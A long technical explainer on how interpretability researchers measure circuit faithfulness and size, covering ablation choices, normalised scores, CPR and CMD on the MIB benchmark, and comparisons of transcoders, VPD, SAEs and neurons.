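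Graph 1 has no added cross-entropy, although it swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. Graph 2 has negative added cross-entropy because it predicts the right token better than the network does. KL divergence is positive for both because both differ from the network. KL divergence is the better choice if the graph should describe the network, including its mistakes. Added cross-entropy is better for measuring how much of the network's ability the graph preserves. When added cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, decreases on some can cancel increases on others. This can't happen with KL divergence, which is never negative.

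A simpler alternative is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, call this the circuit error and found that it closely tracked KL divergence in their experiments.

### Reading a loss gap as lost training

It's hard to tell whether an added loss of 0.2 is large. Braun and colleagues convert it into pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the original model's training when its loss equalled the graph's, and report the share of the total training compute used by then. For their four-layer model, this gives:

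| Subcomponents kept | Added loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The first 0.01 of added loss is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the compute, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. Adding another 0.08 near the bottom of the table is equivalent to losing less than 4%.

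The percentage depends on how the original model was trained, which makes it hard to compare across models. If the model's loss barely improved in the second half of training, even a tiny increase in loss would count as losing half the compute. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier result of 10% for GPT-4 with one layer's activations replaced by those of an SAE with 16 million features. Their own figures of 8% to 27% cover every layer they decomposed, but in a far smaller model, and they warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently. Even with equal loss, the graph and the half-trained model may fail on different tokens.

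### The normalised task score

For a single behaviour, researchers often start from a score $m$ such as the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full network's $m$ scores 1.

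Scores above 1 are possible. Say the full network prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 logits, the empty circuit has a score of −1, and a circuit prefers "Mary" by 4. Then

$$f(C) = \frac{4 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 1.25$$

A score of 1.25 means the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the network does, typically because it leaves out parts that push towards the wrong one. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that push towards the wrong name on the Mary and John task. A circuit that scores 1.25 is therefore less faithful than one that scores 1, and only as close to the network's behaviour as one that prefers "Mary" by 2 logits and scores 0.75.

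The score can also exceed 1 when the denominator is small or negative. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to one multiple-choice question. Its $m$ was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the other three, and ablation used values from a corrupted version of the question. On one question, the full model scored −0.04, the empty circuit −0.16 and a circuit with 5,000 edges 0.10. The denominator was only 0.12, so $f$ was 2.15. On another, the full model scored 0.17, the empty circuit 0.39 and a circuit with 250,000 edges 0.09. That circuit scored lower than both, but $f$ was 1.32 because the numerator and denominator were both negative.

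Wu and Barez propose a version that treats overshooting and undershooting alike:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(N) - m(C)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

This gives 0 and 0.68 for the two circuits. The score always lies between 0 and 1, but a bad circuit and a terrible one can both get 0. For a circuit that covers a whole task, researchers usually average $m$ over all the prompts before dividing. This makes very small denominators less likely, but a circuit can score 1 by overshooting on half the prompts and undershooting on the rest.

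### Completeness of a circuit

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "completeness" as another name for necessity. The test ablates only the circuit and measures the remaining task accuracy, which should be close to zero if the circuit is complete.

A faithful circuit can still fail this test, as in the earlier example of two neurons that each supply a variable's name. A circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1. But if we ablate that circuit, the other neuron still supplies the name and the network gets the answer right, so the circuit is incomplete.

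The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity, calculated without ablation. A graph with a completeness of 0.9 may still be missing a backup neuron.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

All of these tests except reconstruction error depend on what replaces the ablated parts. Take an invented node whose value is 11 when a string opened with a double quotation mark and 9 when it opened with a single one. The model's preference for closing with a double mark is twice the node's value minus 20. On a string that opened with a double mark:

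| Ablation | Node's value | Preference for a double mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −20 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Resample, from a single-mark string | 9 | −2 |

Zero ablation removes the node's whole contribution, including a constant part that carries no information about the prompt but that the rest of the network relies on. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes the information. Resample ablation replaces the information with that from another prompt, so it tests whether the node distinguishes the two prompts.

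Zero ablation is a natural choice for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs. For a neuron or attention head whose output is never near zero, zero ablation may mainly measure the damage from an unusual value. Resampling suits questions about a specific contrast, such as which of two names the model gives a higher probability.

The choice of ablation also changes the normalised score. If this node were the whole network, $m(\varnothing)$ would be −20 with zero ablation, 0 with mean ablation and −2 with resample ablation. A circuit with a preference of 1 would then score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.75 respectively.

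The choice of ablation can also change the size of the circuit that a search finds. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Their search returned 28 edges with mean ablation and 16 when the replacement values came from another prompt, with almost the same circuit error (0.19 and 0.20). In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that replacing values outside a circuit can make the worse of two equally large circuits score higher.

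### Sweeping the size

To draw a curve for one network and one method:

1. Rank the edges, or train the masks, on one set of prompts.
2. Choose sizes that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 edges.
3. At each size, ablate everything else in the same way and measure faithfulness on the same held-out prompts.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and other samples of prompts, and show the spread at each size.
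5. Plot size on a log scale, with random circuits of the same sizes for comparison.

The data and ablation need to stay fixed because an easier set of prompts can raise the whole curve even if the circuits stay the same. The random circuits show how much of the score comes from size alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and all 75 rank above every random set.

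A linear axis would crowd the small graphs together. MIB, the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses graphs with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Seven of these ten sizes would fall in the first tenth of the plot.

Measured faithfulness can fall as well as rise when edges are added, since an added edge may push towards the wrong answer. The Pareto frontier keeps only the graphs that score higher than every smaller one. This is reasonable for someone choosing a graph to read, but if the scores are noisy, it also favours graphs that scored well by chance.

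Resampling the prompts can change the resulting circuit substantially. Méloux and colleagues resampled them 100 times and reran the search each time, for three models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the edges that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this overlap is at least 80%.

Error bars on the faithfulness curve wouldn't necessarily reveal this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of ranking edges and finds no consistent difference in faithfulness, but one of them gives more similar circuits when the data are resampled. The overlap between circuits is therefore worth reporting next to the curve. Overlap isn't enough by itself, since a method that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would score perfectly.

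The seeds should also match the claim. Repeating the search with different seeds on one network is enough to support a claim about that network, but showing that some type of training produces smaller circuits requires several networks for each type of training being compared.

### Three ways to summarise a curve

**Size at a fixed faithfulness** measures the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target faithfulness score. It's easy to interpret and suits someone who needs a certain accuracy. But if the curve is nearly flat around the target, a tiny change in the score can make the measured size several times larger.

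**Faithfulness at a fixed size** can be computed even if no circuit reaches the target faithfulness, and it suits someone who can examine only a limited number of edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses it with circuits that contain 5% of the edges. The size is hard to choose because every method scores near 0 if it's too small and near 1 if it's too large.

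**Area** combines all the sizes in one number, so there is no need to choose a target. The scale of the horizontal axis determines how much each size counts.

### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues use two areas. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

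The benchmark measures $f$ at its ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. For circuits made of nodes or neurons, it first converts their size into a number of edges. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0.

The two areas, CPR and CMD, add up to about 1 and contain the same information unless some circuits score above 1. A method whose circuits all scored 1.3 would have a CPR of 1.3, better than a perfect copy of the network, and a CMD of 0.3. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help the model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including the parts that hurt its performance.

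Like the SCALAR score, both integrals use a linear size axis and so give little weight to sparse circuits. Consider two invented methods:

| Share of edges | Method A | Method B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2% to 50% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| **CPR** | **0.922** | **0.985** |
| **CMD** | **0.077** | **0.014** |

Method B does better on both scores, but method A gives a useful circuit with a quarter as many edges. In GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges at this level of detail, A's circuit would have about 160 edges, compared with about 650 for B's. A's lead among circuits with under 2% of the edges adds only 0.010 to its CPR. B's lead among larger circuits adds 0.073, mostly from circuits with thousands of edges.

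The ten sizes therefore have very unequal weights. Joining the points with straight lines gives the circuits at 20%, 50% and 100% about 85% of the total weight, and the four smallest only 1.4%. A logarithmic axis reverses the ranking of A and B, with an average score of 0.755 for A and 0.616 for B.

The linear axis also gives a useless method a CPR above 0. If every circuit except the whole network had a faithfulness of 0, the straight line from 50% to 100% would still give a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits in GPT-2 get almost exactly these values on the Mary and John task.

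Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs, which ranks edges by attribution with integrated gradients, performed best overall among the methods they tested. Measuring each edge's effect exactly, by ablating it alone, did not always work better. On the Mary and John task, exact ablation gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG-inputs gave 0.02. Exact ablation is so slow that it was run on fewer prompts, and it ignores how edges interact.

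The ablation used in the search also made a big difference. In GPT-2, circuits from plain attribution had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used values from another prompt and 0.29 when it used averages. The final test always used values from another prompt, so this result mainly shows the advantage of searching with the same ablation as the test.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how far CPR and CMD can diverge. Its method, GIM, changes the gradients to account for parts that compensate for one another. GIM's average CPR on the benchmark was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, but the two methods had about equally good CMD. On the Mary and John task in Gemma-2, GIM reached a CPR of 3.54, which means that, averaged over the size axis, its circuits improved on the empty circuit by about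 3.5 times as much as the full model did. GIM is therefore good at finding helpful edges, but these circuits poorly describe how strongly the model prefers the right name.

### When two curves cross

The choice of summary matters most when neither curve is better everywhere. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same text. The standard copy was trained normally. The robust copy was also trained to predict well when an attack shifted its token embeddings in whatever direction raised the loss most. After this training, both copies were over 99% accurate on the Mary and John task.

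Elimadi ranked the edges by attribution and gave the ablated ones their values from a prompt with the names swapped. These are the normalised scores for the larger circuits:

| Edges kept | Standard | Robust |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At a target of 70%, the standard model needs a circuit of 512 edges and the robust model needs 1,000. Both need 1,000 at 85%. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the robust model 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. The order also reverses when the models are compared at equal circuit sizes, where the standard model scores higher at 512 edges and lower at every larger size in the table.

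The standard model has the larger area, 0.87 to 0.60. Elimadi calculated the area on a logarithmic axis without dividing by the axis length, so the maximum is about 10.4. Both areas are small because most circuits with under 128 edges score below 0, meaning they give the wrong name an even larger advantage over the right one than the empty circuit does. The standard model's lead comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 512 edges. These cover about 60% of the axis, and none that Elimadi tested scored above 0.32.

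On a linear axis, the same scores average 0.944 for the standard model and 0.964 for the robust one, which reverses their ranking. A linear axis gives most of the weight to circuits too large to read, whereas this logarithmic axis favors circuits too small to do the task. Computing the area only over a range of useful sizes would help, but that range would also have to be reported.

The gaps at 90% and 95% are less precise than they look. The standard model's curve is almost flat from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so lowering the target from 90% to 87% would reduce its circuit from 4,000 edges to about 1,000. The robust model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but falls back to 0.92 at 4,000. If we required the score to stay above 95% at all larger sizes, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and the gap would shrink from eightfold to twofold. Elimadi also notes that each curve actually crosses its target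 between the reported size and the next smaller size tested, so the models' circuits could differ in size by almost a factor of two at 85%, where they appear tied.

The direction of the result has better support. Four robust models passed Elimadi's checks, and they all needed 1,000 to 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. But all four were compared with the same standard model. In a second pair, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The two standard models differ by a factor of two at 95%, which gives some idea of how much the size can vary between training runs.

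Elimadi's main question was whether a model with simpler features also has smaller circuits. On this task, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. This difference appeared to have no effect on circuit size at the 85% target but a large effect at 95%, so someone who checked only one target would have missed the discrepancy.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

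The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on three teams that entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the edge scores of several existing methods. Another kept the existing scores and improved how it selected edges from them. The third scored whole paths from input to output.

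The table compares the baseline with the best combined method and the edge-selection method on three tests that all of them completed. The last test consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object.

| | Baseline (EAP-IG-inputs) | Combined scores | Edge selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CMD, names, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CMD, colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
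| CPR, names, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| CPR, names, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| CPR, colours, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 |

Combining scores gave the best CPR, and edge selection had the best CMD on the names task. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. Results also varied between models. Path scoring had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Edge selection did much worse than the baseline on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14.

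The combined methods have scores for only three of the eleven model-task pairs, and edge selection has scores for nine. CMD scores on the names task are so low that we can learn little from them about sparse circuits. In the invented example, Method B's circuits with up to 1% of the edges were useless, but its CMD of 0.014 would still put it among the leaders on the names task.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, describe the edge-selection method in more detail. They made three changes to the usual procedure:

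- They rescored the edges on ten resamples of the data and dropped those whose scores weren't reliably positive or negative. In GPT-2 on the names task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.
- They reserved a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.
- They replaced greedy selection, which adds edges one at a time from the output backwards, with an integer program. It finds the set with the highest total score in which every node has a connection on both sides.

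The gains were modest. Nikankin and colleagues chose one combination of changes for each metric and tested it on six model-task pairs. CMD improved on four of the six, by less than 5% each time, and got worse on the other two. CPR also improved on four, and its largest gain was from 2.27 to 2.51.

On the validation data, dropping the unreliable edges improved CPR on all six pairs but worsened Qwen-2.5's CMD on the names task, raising it from 0.025 to 0.285. A method's CPR and CMD also describe different sets of circuits, because the benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores when it builds circuits for CPR and by their absolute scores when it builds them for CMD.

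In early experiments, the integer program found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores are inaccurate. Another likely cause is that attribution methods score each edge separately.

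## Comparing methods that count different things

Fifty attention heads and fifty neurons both make a circuit of 50 nodes, but an attention head in GPT-2 Small has almost 200,000 weights and a neuron about 1,500. Learned parts also differ in size, and in how much of the network's computation they contain. This table compares them in a four-layer model with 768 residual-stream channels and 3,072 neurons per MLP, the dimensions of the model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*:

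| Unit | What it contains | Numbers per unit |
|---|---|---:|
| Neuron | Reads one direction, applies a nonlinearity, writes one direction | 1,536 |
| SAE feature | Detects and rewrites a direction at one place, and does none of the MLP's work | 1,536 |
| Per-layer transcoder feature | Same form as a neuron, but learned | 1,536 |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature, first layer | Reads one direction, writes to four MLP outputs | 3,840 |
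| Rank-one piece of an MLP matrix | Reads one direction and writes one, on one side of the nonlinearity | 3,840 |

A plot that puts all five on one axis labelled "L0" treats them as equal.

### Converting neurons and modules into edges

The MIB benchmark has to rank circuits made of edges, whole modules and single neurons on one scale. Mueller and colleagues do this by treating a kept module as all its outgoing edges, and a partly kept module as a fraction of them. Their weighted edge count is

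$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

where $(u,v)$ is an edge from module $u$ to module $v$, $N_u$ is the set of neurons in $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit.

If a circuit keeps 5% of the neurons in a module with 100 outgoing edges, each edge counts as 0.05 and the total is 5. If it keeps every neuron, the total is 100 with all the edges and 3 with only three of them. Dividing the total by the number of possible edges gives the circuit size that CPR and CMD use.

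Circuits made of whole modules do badly on this scale. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution scores gave a CMD of 0.38 when applied to nodes and 0.03 when applied to edges. Mueller and colleagues think this is because including one node means including so many edges. Each neuron is also counted as if it used all its module's connections equally, so a neuron that affects only one later module adds as much to the count as one that affects all 100.

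The formula would work poorly for learned features because it divides by the number of units in the module. If a module has 768 neurons and a circuit keeps 38 of them, those 38 count as about 5 edges. If we replaced the neurons with an SAE of 24,576 features and kept 38 of those, they would count as 0.15 edges. A bigger dictionary would make every circuit look smaller, a problem SCALAR's relative score also has.

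### Three counts for subcomponents and transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They replace all four of the model's MLPs at once and measure the added cross-entropy. Because there is no obvious exchange rate between a subcomponent and a transcoder feature, they plot the loss against three different counts:

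- **Units per module** is the number of active features in a transcoder layer, or of active subcomponents in a weight matrix.
- **Units per MLP reconstruction** is the number of units that help produce one MLP's output. For VPD this covers both of the MLP's matrices, and for a cross-layer transcoder it includes features from earlier layers.
- **Active parameters** is the total number of weights in the active units.

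In an invented model with the dimensions above, three decompositions of the third layer increase the loss by the same amount. VPD has 16 active subcomponents in each matrix, the per-layer transcoder has 30 active features, and the cross-layer transcoder has 18 active features in every layer.

| Count | VPD | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Units per module | 16 | 30 | 18 |
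| Units per MLP reconstruction | 32 | 30 | 54 |
| Active parameters | 122,880 | 46,080 | 41,472 |

Each method has the smallest graph by one of the counts. The cross-layer transcoder's unit count rises from 18 to 54 because features from the first three layers all write to this MLP. For the parameter count, the table includes only the features that read at this layer, so that a sum over layers counts each feature once. Each of these features has one reading vector and two writing vectors, or $3 \times 768 = 2{,}304$ parameters.

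Units per module seems the weakest of the three measures, since it compares half an MLP with a whole one. Units per reconstruction is closer to the number of things a person has to look at. The parameter count accounts for differences in unit size, but as described it leaves out the network that predicts causal importance. A transcoder feature's reading vector also determines when the feature is active, whereas a VPD subcomponent needs that network, so its own weights don't fully explain when it matters.

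The choice of count can also influence what a transcoder learns. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* points out that once a feature is active, writing to more layers doesn't increase L0. Penalties that include decoder size barely discourage it either, because they use the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Four vectors of length 1 join into a vector of length 2, so the penalty for writing to four layers is twice the penalty for writing to one, not four times. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers. Units per reconstruction would count each of those early features once for every layer it writes to, while units per module counts it only once.

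In the real comparison, VPD had a lower added loss than both types of transcoder at a given size, whichever count Bushnaq and colleagues used, so its advantage is unlikely to come from the counting method. It could still come from training, because VPD is trained to preserve the whole model's output, which is what the plot measures, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct individual MLP outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this is arguably unfair to the transcoders.

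### The rematch with equal training objectives

They therefore trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, as VPD does. This raises a question about what each transcoder should read, because replacing an early MLP changes the residual stream that later ones receive. There are three protocols:

- **Clean-input:** all the MLPs are replaced, but each transcoder reads the residual stream from a run of the original model.
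- **Error-propagating:** all the MLPs are replaced, and each transcoder reads the altered residual stream, including errors from earlier transcoders. This is what happens when the replacement model runs by itself.
- **Single-layer:** only one MLP is replaced at a time, and the results are averaged over layers.

If a transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, it would do well under all three. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with an average of 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, using one protocol for each, and then tested them under the others. These are the added losses for per-layer transcoders:

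| Training | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four inserted) |

VPD no longer had a clear lead. Its added loss was between about 0.32 and 0.42 under every protocol, and clean-input transcoders with 16 active features reached 0.23 under their own protocol, where VPD had 0.42. But when the clean-input transcoders read the altered residual stream, their added loss was 2.9, which means that the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of 18. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

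A transcoder with 16 features may not be the right size to compare with VPD. VPD uses 205 subcomponents per position across 24 matrices, or about 8.5 per matrix. If the MLP matrices are typical, VPD uses about 17 subcomponents for the two matrices in each MLP, almost the same as the transcoder's 16 features. But VPD would then have about 2.7 times as many active parameters (65,280 against 24,576), so the transcoder would have both the smaller graph and the lower loss under its own protocol.

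Bushnaq and colleagues think the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors. A later transcoder can lower the final loss by correcting a predictable error in an earlier one, even though the MLP it replaces makes no such correction. The correction becomes harmful when the test changes the errors or the inputs. VPD uses pieces of the original weights and keeps the original nonlinearities, so Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as a subset of the MLP's computation. On this view, VPD has a higher loss in the matched test because it is faithful to that computation.

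The test may not show quite this much, because some of VPD's stability may come from more varied training. VPD's training removes random amounts of random subcomponents from random sets of matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues say exposes it to situations like all three protocols. Each transcoder was trained under only one. Transcoders trained on a mixture of protocols would be a useful control.

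The other problem is that the KL objective changes what a transcoder learns. It rewards a good final prediction without requiring each transcoder to match its own MLP, which makes compensation possible. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained decompositions from different random seeds and measured how closely each unit matched its nearest counterpart in the other run, with 1 being a perfect match. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to reconstruct MLP outputs but only 0.44 when trained on the final prediction. VPD scored 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. Matching the objectives made the loss comparison fairer but replaced the usual transcoders with less reproducible ones.

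The mismatched tests are good evidence that transcoders trained on the final output can reach a low loss through a different computation from the network's, but weaker evidence that VPD found the network's own computation.

### Giving each method the same kind of unit

Another option is to apply every method to the same weight matrix, so that their units have the same form. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, write the matrix's output as

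$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

where component $c$ reads along $v_c$, writes along $u_c$, and contributes only when its gate $g_c$ is open. They show that a transcoder is a special case. Ignoring biases, $v_c$ is a feature's encoder direction, $u_c$ is its decoder direction, and $g_c$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Every unit is then a rank-one matrix of the same size, so counting units and counting their parameters give the same ranking.

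Cao and colleagues compared their method, ASPD, with VPD and a transcoder on one matrix from each of three models, with 32 components active on average. ASPD opens each component's gate when a learned activation feature is active, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. To test interpretability, they showed a language model four passages where a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD, but for VPD it succeeded only 20% of the time, the rate for random guessing. VPD's components also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 between pairs, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

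The methods had the same number of active components, but VPD's were far less useful to a reader. In the four-layer model, by contrast, Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's subcomponents highly interpretable. Adding ASPD's local training signal to VPD improved its interpretability and diversity, but it still fell short of ASPD. Part of VPD's difficulty in larger models may therefore be that it has to learn about a matrix from an output many layers later. The developers of a competing method made this comparison, and VPD might do better with settings chosen for these models.

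SAEs and transcoders are easier to match. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains both with the same architecture and setup at three depths of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], separately for its image and text streams. Both have to produce the MLP's output, but the SAE receives that output as its input, while the transcoder receives the MLP's input. The transcoders had a similar or slightly better trade-off between L0 and reconstruction error in all six cases, even though the SAEs' task might seem easier.

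A good trade-off doesn't establish that the units are the right ones, which requires a network whose units are already known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of eight known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active:

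| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity between a neuron's writing direction and the closest learned one | 0.465 | 0.709 |

Similarity here is the cosine between the two vectors, so 1 means the same direction. The transcoder did better on both measures, and the ranking held with four or 16 active features and with other training variants. This test suits transcoders unusually well because its MLP, unlike an ordinary one, has the form of a transcoder with the same number of units. Even so, the transcoder recovered the true directions only approximately while leaving just 1% of the variation unexplained, so units can be noticeably wrong even when reconstruction error is very low.

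### Neurons as a baseline

Researchers often justify SAEs and transcoders by showing that they give smaller circuits than neurons do, but this result depends on which values count as neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, released in January 2026, notes that earlier work had used an MLP's outputs, the values after its second weight matrix, instead of its activations.

The study used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents are". Each node was one neuron or feature at one token position, and the study set every node outside the circuit to its average. Each MLP in this model has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 outputs, yet circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

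The suggested explanation is that the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to organise its computation around individual activations. Nothing similar favours individual output channels, so a single meaningful direction can be spread over thousands of them, and a circuit that needs that direction has to include them all. MIB also counts the entries of an MLP's output vector as its "neurons", so neuron circuits can probably be smaller than its neuron-level results indicate.

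Activations still needed slightly larger circuits than SAE features when the ranking came from integrated gradients. The gap closed with a different attribution method called RelP:

1. Run the model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP gates at the values they take there. The remaining computation is linear.
2. Halve the gradient wherever two branches multiply each other, so that the two branches don't both get full credit.
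3. Multiply each node's gradient by the difference between its activation on this prompt and on a contrasting one.

RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same study. With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, about as good as SAE circuits of the same size. RelP only slightly improved circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs, and didn't improve those from SAEs on the residual stream. The SAEs' earlier advantage therefore came partly from integrated gradients ranking SAE features better than neurons.

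A circuit with 200 nodes can still be hard to read if it has many edges. The edge experiments started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges per example. The best method needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. Neurons matched SAEs in the number of nodes, but they may not match them in the number of edges, since the edge experiments covered only neurons.

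Shabalin and Piotrowski made a broader comparison in October 2026, using sparse neurons and transcoders to replace whole MLPs. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, since these respond to different inputs, and kept the $k$ largest. Without further training, this gave a normalised reconstruction error above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than always predicting the average. Ameisen and colleagues, who simply zeroed the weaker activations, had also found that neurons were worse than transcoders.

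Training a single linear map on the sparse MLP's output lowered the KL divergence from the original model below that of the transcoders, although the reconstruction error remained higher. Adding another linear map that let the layer's input bypass the sparse neurons reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that transcoders use some of their capacity on parts of the MLP's output that hardly affect the model's behaviour.

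However, the linear map's training included the KL divergence, and the transcoders got no equivalent extra training. VPD had the same kind of advantage in its first comparison. The map adds no units, since one can multiply it into the MLP's second matrix, but it changes every neuron's writing direction. The result is a good replacement that keeps the network's own reading directions but has writing directions the network doesn't use.

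Other tests gave mixed results. For graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of public transcoders, Gemma Scope, had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but less interpretable over a wider range of activations. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the selected transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with almost never for neurons. This is a good reason to use transcoders to study such narrow concepts, even if neurons reproduce the model's predictions better.

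### Error nodes and large dictionaries

Error nodes can make an SAE or transcoder graph look simpler than it is. The subject–verb study included an SAE's error in the circuit as a node if its attribution score was high enough. That node counted the same as one feature or neuron, although it could contain an arbitrary, unexplained vector of 4,096 numbers. A circuit with 199 features and one error node therefore counts as the same size as a circuit with 200 neurons, but it may leave much more unexplained.

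Error nodes reduce the edge count too, because they have no incoming edges in an attribution graph. Neuron circuits don't need error nodes. VPD has a remainder for each matrix, but the whole-model losses that Bushnaq and colleagues report are computed without it. It would be fairer to score SAE and transcoder circuits twice, once with the errors and once without. If most of the faithfulness disappears without the errors, the features explain less than the first score suggests.

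Another hidden cost is the dictionary. L0 ignores how many features there are to choose from. Draye and colleagues give the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder as

$$N = \left(\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + L\right) e\,d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of residual-stream channels and $e$ is the number of features per layer divided by $d$. For Llama-3.2-1B with $e = 48$, this comes to about 27.4 billion, more than 20 times the size of the model. The formula includes each feature's writing vectors for later layers but not the one for its own layer. Adding those would bring the total to about 30.6 billion.

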